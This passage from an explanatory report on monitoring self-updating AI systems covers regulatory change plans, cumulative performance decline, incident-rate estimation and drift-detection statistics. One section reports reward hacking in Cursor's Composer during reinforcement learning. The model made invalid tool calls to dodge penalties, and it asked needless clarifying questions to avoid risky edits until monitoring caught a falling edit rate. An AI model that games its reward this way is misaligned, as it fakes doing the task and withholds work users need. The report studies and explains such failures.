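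The American and European systems differ most in who checks that plan. FDA staff review it before the product goes on sale. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, Article 43 has the provider do the assessment without an outside body, so the provider both sets and approves the limits on its system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition leaves fewer changes that require a new one. CERRE argues that learning must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but Article 43(4) does not say how wide those limits may be.

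There is less reason to set overly wide limits on what a system may change after release if a new assessment is cheap. CERRE notes that under the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect.

Article 15(4), the rule on feedback loops, restricts learning more directly. A provider that declares a loop in advance may avoid a new assessment under Article 43, but it must still mitigate the loop, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

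If recruiters interview only the applicants whom the hiring tool ranks highly, and the tool learns from those interviews, it will never receive evidence that it rejected a good candidate. The article could require the provider to weaken this loop, for example by sending recruiters a random 2% of low-ranked applicants, with the scores hidden, and letting the tool learn from what the recruiters decide. The article refers to "possibly biased outputs", so it is unclear whether it covers a loop that makes the tool worse for everyone equally.

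### A new version every five hours

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is an unusually well-described case of fast updating. A coding assistant is on neither of the Act's high-risk lists, so its updates need only the company's own approval. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn high numerical rewards.

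Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from people using the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. The new version goes out to users only if it passes an evaluation gate, a set of tests that check whether anything has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps the training because the feedback comes from almost the same model that Cursor is adjusting.

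Cursor also ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. With the new version, the assistant's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. Testing both versions at once is better than comparing one month with the next because both groups work under the same conditions. But the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures also reflect user satisfaction and don't show whether the code was safe, since an edit with a security hole can stay in a codebase for years.

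The training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved the tool calls it often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second problem was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A single question about an ambiguous request looks like good behaviour, and the programmer has no reason to complain. Across all users, though, the share of responses containing edits was falling, and the post says it would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor's staff noticed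 the fall through monitoring, traced it to a quirk in the reward and changed the formula.

In this second case, Cursor saw the outcome before it found the cause. A rule requiring it to identify a fault before acting would have delayed the correction. This case was easy because Cursor controlled the whole training process and could search it for the cause. The evaluation gate evidently did not prevent the decline, perhaps because the tests did not measure the editing rate or because each version's drop was too small to make it fail.

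Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for a coding assistant, whose users suffer from its mistakes and notice many of them. It would be much less true of the hiring tool, because its users are recruiters and the people it harms are applicants, whose reactions never enter the training data.

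A change plan could also delay a repair like this one. Suppose a medical device had the same problem and its plan covered only retraining on new data. The harmful updates would be authorised if they passed the plan's tests, but a new reward formula would probably need a new application. The FDA's guidance mentions loss functions, the formulas that score a model's errors during training, among the parts a manufacturer may plan to modify. A careful manufacturer would therefore include repairs to the reward, and tests for them, in its plan.

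### How small changes add up

If a change plan limits only each individual update, many small losses can add up, as described earlier. Requiring every update to improve something does not prevent this. For example, a screening test might correctly flag 90% of ill patients and correctly clear 90% of healthy ones. Its plan allows a new version if neither figure falls by more than five points and at least one rises. If each update lowers one figure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating between them, every update meets the plan's conditions, but both figures fall by 1.25 points every two updates.

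| Version | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared | Compared with previous version | Compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% | Passes | Fails |
| 16 | 80% | 80% | Passes | Fails |

After 16 updates, all of which passed, the test makes twice as many errors of both kinds. If the plan had also compared each update with the original under the same rule, it would have stopped the second update.

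The starting figures are invented, but the pattern of gains and losses comes from a simulation by Feng and colleagues. They call the result "bio-creep", a term from drug testing, where approving a series of drugs that are each "not much worse" than the last can end in approving a poor one. In their simulation, both figures consistently got worse when each version was tested only against the latest approved one.

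Testing proposed versions only against the original fails in a different way. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. By then the original was such an easy standard that the policy worked about as badly as approving every version.

The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the last modified version. This is a large improvement and probably the minimum that a plan should contain, but gains can still be lost gradually. Suppose a system starts at 80% accuracy, improves to 95%, and then loses one point with each update under a plan that allows losses of up to two. After fifteen of these updates it is back at 80%, even though it passed both comparisons every time. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far, which would stop the decline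 at 93%.

Each added comparison is another test that can pass a bad version by chance. A provider that tested a candidate every five hours would test about 1,750 a year. If a tenth of them were harmful and the test passed 5% of those, about nine harmful versions would reach users. One of Feng and colleagues' policies limits this with an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals. In their simulations, the cap was 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the provider gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. This controlled the creep without blocking many good updates. When good and bad proposals alternated, however, simply comparing each candidate with the latest version produced slightly better systems on average, because it approved improvements more readily.

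These guarantees assume that the patients and their illnesses stay much the same. Feng and colleagues write that it becomes difficult even to define a bad approval if conditions change so often that the better of two versions in March is the worse one in April. Drift can also make the original a weak standard. A fraud model from three years ago may catch so little of today's fraud that almost any replacement beats it. A plan should therefore also set an absolute minimum for performance, and the provider should run the old and new versions on the same recent cases, which requires keeping the original in working order. For an assistant whose memory changes while its weights stay the same, the original is the assistant with an empty memory.

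A fixed comparison also detects changes only in the measures chosen before release. Comparing Composer with its version from a month earlier would have revealed the fall in editing, even if no single update caused much of it, but only if the comparison counted edits.

### When an approved update upsets another system

Even a plan that limits the total change in one system may not protect people who depend on several systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. The third monitors patients on the ward and uses more sensitive alarms for those the first system rated as high-risk. The fourth helps to allocate beds, partly based on the third system's warnings.

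The first company then recalibrates its system on newer data, as its change plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now stands for a different level of risk. If some patients move from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, the ward system will give them less sensitive alarms, which nobody has tested on such patients. The ward system may therefore perform worse even though nobody changed it and the update improved the first company's system on every test in the change plan.

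The FDA's guidance partly addresses this by having manufacturers consider whether they need to test their software together with other devices. But the company that makes the risk score may not know which alarms depend on it, while the hospital does. It would therefore make sense for the plan to require notice to the hospital before each recalibration, and for the hospital to check the ward alarms against data from recent patients before accepting the update.

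## Planning what to measure before release

The hospital can check its ward alarms against recent patients only if someone recorded when the alarms sounded and what happened to the patients afterwards. It has to arrange this before the system goes into use, because it can't recover much of that information later.

Practitioners seem to find it hard to decide what to record. In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, for staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshop discussions with a review of 87 papers and lists six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, its security,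 its compliance with the law, and its wider effects on people.

### Writing the plan

A monitoring plan can start with a list of the people the system could harm. These people are often not its users, as with the hiring tool's applicants. The list should include groups that the tool might treat differently, such as older applicants, people with career gaps and people writing in a second language. The provider can compare these groups later only if it has arranged a way to identify their members.

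The provider then chooses which outcomes for those people to count, in addition to measures of accuracy. The hiring tool's accuracy might be measured by how often it agrees with recruiters. If the tool picks up their bias against career gaps, its measured accuracy rises while it rejects qualified people more often. To count wrongful rejections, the provider needs a separate judgement of who is qualified, for example from experienced recruiters who assess a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores.

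*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) offers a template for wording such a measure that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. For the hiring tool, the question could be "Of the qualified applicants the tool scores, how many does it reject each quarter?" The provider still has to define "qualified" and decide whether ranking someone 200th counts as rejection. Analysts who made those choices differently could get very different rates from the same data.

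The plan also needs a baseline (the rate of harm at the start) and a comparator (another version or method running at the same time). If wrongful rejections rise from 10% to 12% over a year, the baseline shows the rise but not whether the tool's learning or a different mix of applicants caused it. If the original version, run on the same applications, also wrongly rejects 12%, the learning probably did not cause the rise. A comparison with human recruiters would help to show whether applicants would be better off without the tool.

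Next, the provider decides how to record exposure, meaning the number of uses, users or hours over which it counts harms. The unit matters because 50 wrongful rejections of one applicant and one wrongful rejection each of 50 applicants give the same rate per application but very different rates per applicant. For an assistant with memory, the provider should also record how much stored history the assistant had at each use, because violations in the simulated offices described earlier became more common as that history grew.

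Thresholds are best set before release, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. For example, the provider might investigate if wrongful rejections reach 11% and suspend learning at 13%. Each threshold needs a minimum number of cases, so that three mistakes in 20 applications don't suspend learning. It also needs a statistical alarm suited to a system that keeps changing.

Finally, the plan names someone with authority to stop the system, and a deputy for nights and weekends if new versions arrive every few hours. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, and another described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in high-consequence fields. The person named should therefore be able to act without approval from whoever is responsible for sales.

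### Why counts mislead without exposure

Suppose complaints about the hiring tool double in a year. The tool may have become worse, twice as many people may have applied, or a newspaper story may have encouraged more applicants to complain. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried to separate explanations like these using public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news reports.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, from July 2014 to February 2025, with the collisions that companies testing self-driving cars must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. From 2019, California recorded between 1 and 22 collisions every month. The database never had more than four incidents in a month and often had none. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12,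 where 1 is a perfect match.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, as public health agencies do during epidemics. The phases ranged from no recorded cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. When they applied the same rules to both records, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

California also requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive autonomously, which researchers need to calculate incident rates. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than worse safety, accounts for the incidents. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the cars may not have become safer.

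They recommend that experts decide the phase, using incident data as one input. To demonstrate this, they identified major changes in California's self-driving fleets from the incident reports alone. This is weak support, because they convened no independent panel and already knew the fleets' history.

Deepfakes have no measure of exposure equivalent to mileage, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure for 296 deepfake incidents from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also adjusted for media attention using Google searches. The adjusted figures jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when they changed several settings, but every test used the same stand-in for exposure, and a program's popularity among programmers is weak evidence of how many fakes people make with it.

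Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They based their estimates on user numbers, market shares and OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

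| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Total harm grew about 1.7 times, but the rate of harm nearly halved, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "Mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave that label a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating", meaning that both exposure and the rate of harm are growing.

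The fall in the rate simply reflects the results of OpenAI's own tests. To estimate harm, the researchers multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses in those tests, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way. Raw counts of reported incidents would have been a much worse measure, though. A search of the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about trends, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

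A provider can avoid much of this guesswork because it can count every use on its own servers. It should track the total number of conversations that go badly as well as the rate, because on these estimates the total rose by 1.6 million even as the rate fell.

### How many uses it takes to see a rare harm

A provider that knows the exposure can also work out how much to conclude from seeing no harm. If each use causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a system causes no harm in 3,000 uses, the upper bound on its rate of harm is about 1 in 1,000.

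The same calculation gives the number of uses a provider needs for a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once. At the table's rate of 100,000 uses a day, a version that lasts five hours gets about 20,800 uses.

| True rate of harm | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time needed | Chance of seeing it in five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7.2 hours | 87.5% |
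| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 18.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 30 days | 2.1% |

Detecting that a harm has become more common also takes many more uses than seeing it once. A provider needs about 235,000 uses of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than eleven times the number of uses a version gets in five hours.

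These figures hold only if the provider notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a provider hears of only one harm in ten, 30,000 uses without a report give an upper bound on the rate of harm of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

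*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true rate of harm were above the bound, a test this long would finish without harm at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a view of how safe the system was likely to be before the test.

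### Combining evidence from several versions

A version that lasts five hours isn't used enough to reveal the rarer harms, so its provider has to pool evidence across versions. Ten such versions are used about 208,000 times in total. If none of those uses causes harm, the pooled upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 69,000, compared with about 1 in 7,000 for each version alone.

The pooled bound describes the average of the ten versions. It applies to the newest version only if that version is no more dangerous than the rest. Suppose the first nine are harmless and the tenth harms 1 user in 10,000. There is a 12.5% chance that the harm will not appear in the tenth version's five hours, and the pooled bound would then make that version look about seven times safer than it is.

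Zhao and colleagues suggest that pooling evidence across versions of a self-driving car may be reasonable, even though the car keeps learning, if a separate mechanism that does not learn prevents most accidents. With such a mechanism, for example one that brings the car to a safe stop, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant. The argument weakens if the learning produces new kinds of failure for the mechanism to catch. The medical practice's assistant could have a similar safeguard, a fixed filter that blocks other patients' records. Its provider could then pool evidence about leaked records across versions more safely than evidence about bad advice, which the filter does not affect.

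For larger changes, the provider can give old evidence partial weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. An assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the car's safety consistent with those beliefs and the evidence.

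After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this confidence to about 89.9%, as would about 120 extra summer scenarios. Further winter scenarios help less and less because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much confidence they can add.

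The example keeps the car's software fixed, and the researchers leave updates to future work, so the ratio of roughly eight old scenarios to one new one should not be applied to a retrained model. The 90% confidence would also be harder to justify after an update. Weather records can support the belief that summer roads are easier, but the main evidence that an update is no worse is the test it passed before release, and such tests miss small losses. Confidence also falls over repeated updates. If a provider is 90% sure that each of ten updates made the system no worse, and treats them as independent, it can be only 35% sure that none of them made it worse.

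Keeping some users on one version for longer may be simpler. If 5% of uses stay on the same version for 30 days, that version gets 150,000 uses, enough to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 50,000 if no harm appears. The provider can also compare this version with newer ones. However, those users wait a month for improvements, including safety fixes unless the provider makes an exception for such fixes.

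### Gaps in the data

**Late or missing outcomes.** Users of Cursor's Composer typically react to a suggested edit within an hour, according to Jackson and colleagues, so Cursor can learn something about a version while it is still in use. Other harms take much longer to appear. If a harm takes 30 days, a provider that releases a version every five hours will have released 144 newer ones by the time it appears. Reports can also be delayed. In Abraham and colleagues' data, reports of self-driving incidents arrived 170 days late on average. One sign of these delays is a recent harm rate that looks good at first and worsens as results come in. A provider can record each outcome under the version that caused it, wait a fixed period before judging that version, and use past delays to estimate how many outcomes are still to come.

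Some outcomes are never observed, and the missing data can look like success. For example, an employer that never interviews the people it rejects may not find out which rejections were mistakes. Blind reviews of a random sample can fill part of this gap, but they are expensive. Rao and colleagues report a need for methods that can monitor a system with only a few checked cases.

**Some subgroups are too small to judge.** A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 10% to 12%, the hiring tool's provider needs about 3,800 qualified applicants before the change and as many after it. It gets that many in two weeks. For a group with only 1,000 qualified applicants a year, the same check would take almost four years before the change and almost four after it. In a group that small, the measured rate can swing widely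 from month to month, or be zero and give false reassurance.

Publishing the upper bound next to each zero would show the uncertainty. If a system has caused no harm in 300 uses by people over 70, its rate of harm for them could still be as high as 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, confirms that the rule of three works for age and gender subgroups, but warns that using the bound as an estimate can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The provider can also combine data from several deployers, or submit pairs of test applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

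**Privacy limits on logging.** Detailed logs help investigators but expose users. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and activity details can still identify users. A provider that logs too little typically finds out when it receives a complaint and can't reconstruct what happened. For example, if the practice had logged the assistant's reply but not the memories the assistant retrieved, it could not explain how Patient A's records reached Patient B.

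A provider can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance which few details it needs from every use, such as the version, the date, a code for each retrieved memory and the user's broad age group. It could keep full conversations only for a small sample of users who agree, and delete them after a set time. Deployers can also calculate rates themselves and share only the totals, if each group is large enough that its total doesn't identify anyone.

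Rao and colleagues found that developers often do not know how people use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report it to them. Contracts that promise privacy to business customers can prevent deployers from sharing logs. Deployers can also miss some use themselves, since employees may use AI through personal accounts.

A provider in this position may see steady use and no complaints while one of its customers is dealing with many. It can also miscalculate the rate of harm. Suppose 100 of the hiring tool's 500 employers audit their rejections and report 2,400 wrongful ones among 20,000 qualified applicants, a rate of 12%. If the provider divides by the 100,000 qualified applicants at all 500 employers, it gets 2.4%, because it has assumed that the other 400 employers had no wrongful rejections. A provider's contracts should therefore require each deployer to report its number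 of uses as well as harms for each version, even when the number of harms is zero.

### What companies say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of eleven AI companies. These frameworks may not reflect everything the companies do internally. Eight clearly described bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Seven described monitoring users, and six described monitoring the system's output. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described ways to trace what happens to their models' output downstream. Meta's framework did not clearly describe any of the practices surveyed.

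Most of these practices look for attacks, misuse or individual failures. The survey had no category for harm rates or exposure, so it cannot show whether the companies calculate them. Automated monitoring alone is also likely to miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The proposed guidelines are more specific than most of the company policies and than Article 72 of the AI Act. Providers would monitor continuously, in proportion to the risk, and set a target for the average time to detect an incident. They would decide how many false alarms and missed incidents to tolerate. Their logs would record inputs, outputs, the model version and every configuration change, in a form that reveals tampering. After detecting an incident, providers would record how many people it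 affected, how long it lasted and how severe it was. They would collect only the personal data they need and document where it goes.

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that these aims conflict, since an investigator may need data that the provider should not keep under a privacy rule. The guidelines also have two weaknesses for adaptive systems. They do not require a running count of uses, so a provider could follow them all and still be unable to calculate a rate of harm. They also recommend resetting baselines and alarm thresholds after model updates. A provider that did this every five hours could miss the kind of gradual decline described earlier, so it should also keep the original baseline.

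## Detecting drift in a system that is itself changing

A provider that keeps its original baseline can compare each month's figures with it. For the hiring tool, those figures might describe the applications it receives, the share of applicants it rejects, or the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects. Each can change without the others, and the last is the hardest to observe.

### What can drift

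*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), a review by an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, divides drift into three types. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, such as a larger share of job applicants who have just left university. Target drift is a change in how common each correct answer is, as when a recession raises the share of applicants who are qualified. Concept drift is a change in the link between inputs and correct answers. If an employer starts to need a new skill, for example, the same application can deserve a different answer.

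These types of drift describe changes in the world around the system. An adaptive system's outputs can also change when the world does not, because the system has learned to treat the same application differently. The effect on applicants is much like that of concept drift, since the tool's answers diverge from the correct ones.

Providers often monitor inputs because they learn the correct answers late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. These measures can miss serious harm. Suppose the hiring tool rejects 2,000 more qualified applicants this year than last, and accepts 2,000 more unqualified ones. The applications look the same as before and the total number of rejections hasn't changed, so neither an input monitor nor a count of rejections would give a warning.

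### What an alarm proves

The opposite error, an alarm without harm, is easy to produce. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did so deliberately with two public models that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each model turns an image into a list h of 1,024 numbers, and then computes five scores, one for each disease:

z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed weights. Because only five scores come out of 1,024 numbers, there are many changes δ for which Wδ = 0. Adding such a change to h leaves every score as it was, since W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. The researchers made six changes of this kind. A monitor that compared summaries of h raised an alarm all six times, although the models' answers were the same to within rounding error. A monitor of the scores raised none.

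The researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The monitor of h raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of scores in 52%. Neither of two signals based on h predicted the rise in the models' Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and what was true) better than guessing the average rise. But a signal based on h ranked best for some other measures of performance, so a monitor's usefulness depends on which kind of harm the provider wants to detect. Both models fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance, so the experiment is better evidence about alarms than about hospital practice.

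An earlier study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), found drift without measured harm in real data. It used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, from before and after COVID-19 appeared. The best drift detector flagged the first wave after a delay, but the model's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it) stayed roughly stable throughout.

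Some patients could still have been harmed while that figure stayed stable, because it was an average over 14 diagnoses. In the researchers' other tests, scores for single diagnoses moved more than averages did. Detection also depended on sample size. When the researchers simulated a rising share of male patients, samples of 500 images never produced a clear signal, while samples of 4,000 did once the increase reached 40%. A small clinic could need months to take that many X-rays.

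A drift alarm shows that recent data differ from the reference data by more than chance would usually explain, but not what caused the change or whether it harmed anyone. The provider should next obtain correct answers for a sample of recent cases, even though input monitoring was meant to make this step unnecessary.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index to check whether today's customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. They sort cases into groups and compute

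PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of cases in group j at the start and pⱼ is the share now. Suppose the hiring tool at first gives 50% of applicants a low score, 30% a medium score and 20% a high score. A year later the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The low group adds (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022, the medium group adds nothing, and the high group adds (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.041. The index is about 0.063.

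*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a customary rule under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2. The hiring tool gives no cause for concern under either rule, even though the share of high scores has risen by half.

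Du Pisanie and colleagues report the criticism that such fixed limits don't account for the number of cases and groups, which affects how much the index varies by chance. With the three groups above and no real change, a sample of 50 applicants would give an index above 0.1 about 8% of the time. With 10,000 applicants, the index would exceed 0.0006 by chance only 5% of the time, so a value of 0.063 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not the other.

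Replacing the limits with a significance test creates a different problem, because the test can flag changes too small to matter. In one example, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The change is statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0015), but few banks would care about it. The provider has to decide how large a change must be to matter, as well as how sure it wants to be that the change is real.

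### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart adds up small deviations that would each look like chance. Suppose that every week experienced recruiters identify 100 qualified applicants and count how many of them the hiring tool rejected. The provider expects 10 and wants to notice a rise to 12. It takes the midpoint, 11, and computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 11)

where xₜ is the week's count. The total rises in bad weeks, falls in good ones and never drops below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later decline. The provider investigates when the total reaches 8.

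| Week | Wrongful rejections | Difference from 11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | +3 | 6 |
| 7 | 13 | +2 | 8 (alarm) |

No single week is unusual, since even the worst count, 14, would occur by chance in about one week in eight. The sequence of weekly counts triggers the alarm. If the true rate stayed at 10%, this chart would give a false alarm about once every eight months, and if the rate rose to 12%, the chart would take six or seven weeks on average to detect the increase. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

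A hospital's patients vary more than these applicants, so Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues adjusted their charts for age and sex in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). They simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray tools at two groups of British hospitals. For each scan, a simple model predicted the probability p that the tool would report a given finding. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) when the tool reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + p) when it does not. If p is 0.1, a report adds 0.60 and its absence subtracts 0.10. If p is 0.5, a report adds only 0.29, because it was more likely to begin with. They simulated 5,000 stable histories for each finding and set the limits so that about 5% of these histories would raise a false alarm.

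In 898 scans from one site, the charts signalled changes in three findings for one tool and one finding for the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts without correcting for the number. The charts also tracked what the tools reported, not whether the reports were right, so a signal of "over-finding" could mean more mistakes or more disease.

### Testing as often as one likes

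A provider with a new version every five hours will want to check its figures constantly, but an ordinary significance test becomes unreliable when repeated. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if run once. If the provider runs it on each day's new data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Retesting all the data collected so far each day raises the chance more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but over a long enough period a false alarm becomes almost certain.

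*SLOACI* (2025), a paper on methods for running experiments, uses the term "peeking" for repeatedly testing data as it accumulates. If the provider knows in advance how many tests it will run, it can divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them. But monitoring has no planned end, so the provider needs a test that stays valid no matter when it stops monitoring.

One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, her expected wealth stays at 1 however she bets. If she stops on reaching 20, her chance of ever getting there is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push her expected wealth above 1. In general, her chance of ever reaching c times her starting wealth is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. A provider that raises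 an alarm when her wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every case.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, build on a version called a conformal test martingale. Each new case gets a score for strangeness, such as the gap between the predicted and the true value. The monitor ranks this score among those of earlier cases and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, with small values for strange cases. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely. The gambler can then multiply her wealth by

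1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 if she expects strange cases, 1 if she expects ordinary ones and 0 if she doesn't bet. With ε = −1, a case with p = 0.1 multiplies her wealth by 1.4, while a case with p = 0.9 reduces it to 0.6 of what it was. Nine cases in a row with p = 0.1 would take her past 20.

This basic test reacts to any change, including harmless ones. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital that starts to see more young adults. The model already predicts well for young adults, so an alarm would be unnecessary. Their method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so it compares a young patient mainly with other young patients. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the second doesn't, the link between inputs and correct answers has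 probably changed.

In experiments on three public datasets, they changed that link and counted how many cases passed before an alarm. They compared the betting method with an established one that tracks how often the model's predicted ranges miss the true value. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm. The figures below are averages over 200 runs.

| Dataset | Cases until alarm, betting method | Cases until alarm, tracking misses |
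|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The method is also designed not to raise an alarm when it can adapt to a shift. In a test with photographs, it raised no alarm when 60% of the images had moderately altered brightness, but did when 70% had severely altered brightness. This spares users needless interruptions. A provider should still record each shift the monitor has adapted to, because users may want to know that the system now operates under conditions nobody tested.

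Two requirements limit the method's use for adaptive systems. The paper's current version adds the condition that the next case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Learning often depends on order, so a system that shapes its own later inputs could break this condition. The method also requires the correct answer for each case soon after the prediction. A hospital can supply this for sepsis, but an employer usually can't for rejected applicants.

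### Detecting failure without correct answers

A provider that lacks correct answers can look for cases where equally plausible models would disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, train a model whose last layer describes a range of possible decision rules. Before release, they draw many rules from this range, apply them to familiar data and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's usual answers. They repeat this on many samples to learn which rates are normal. After release, they do the same with new data and raise an alarm if the highest rate exceeds those from 90% of the earlier samples.

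They tested the method on data they knew would make the models worse. The table gives the share of tests in which the method detected the problem.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs from a new collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

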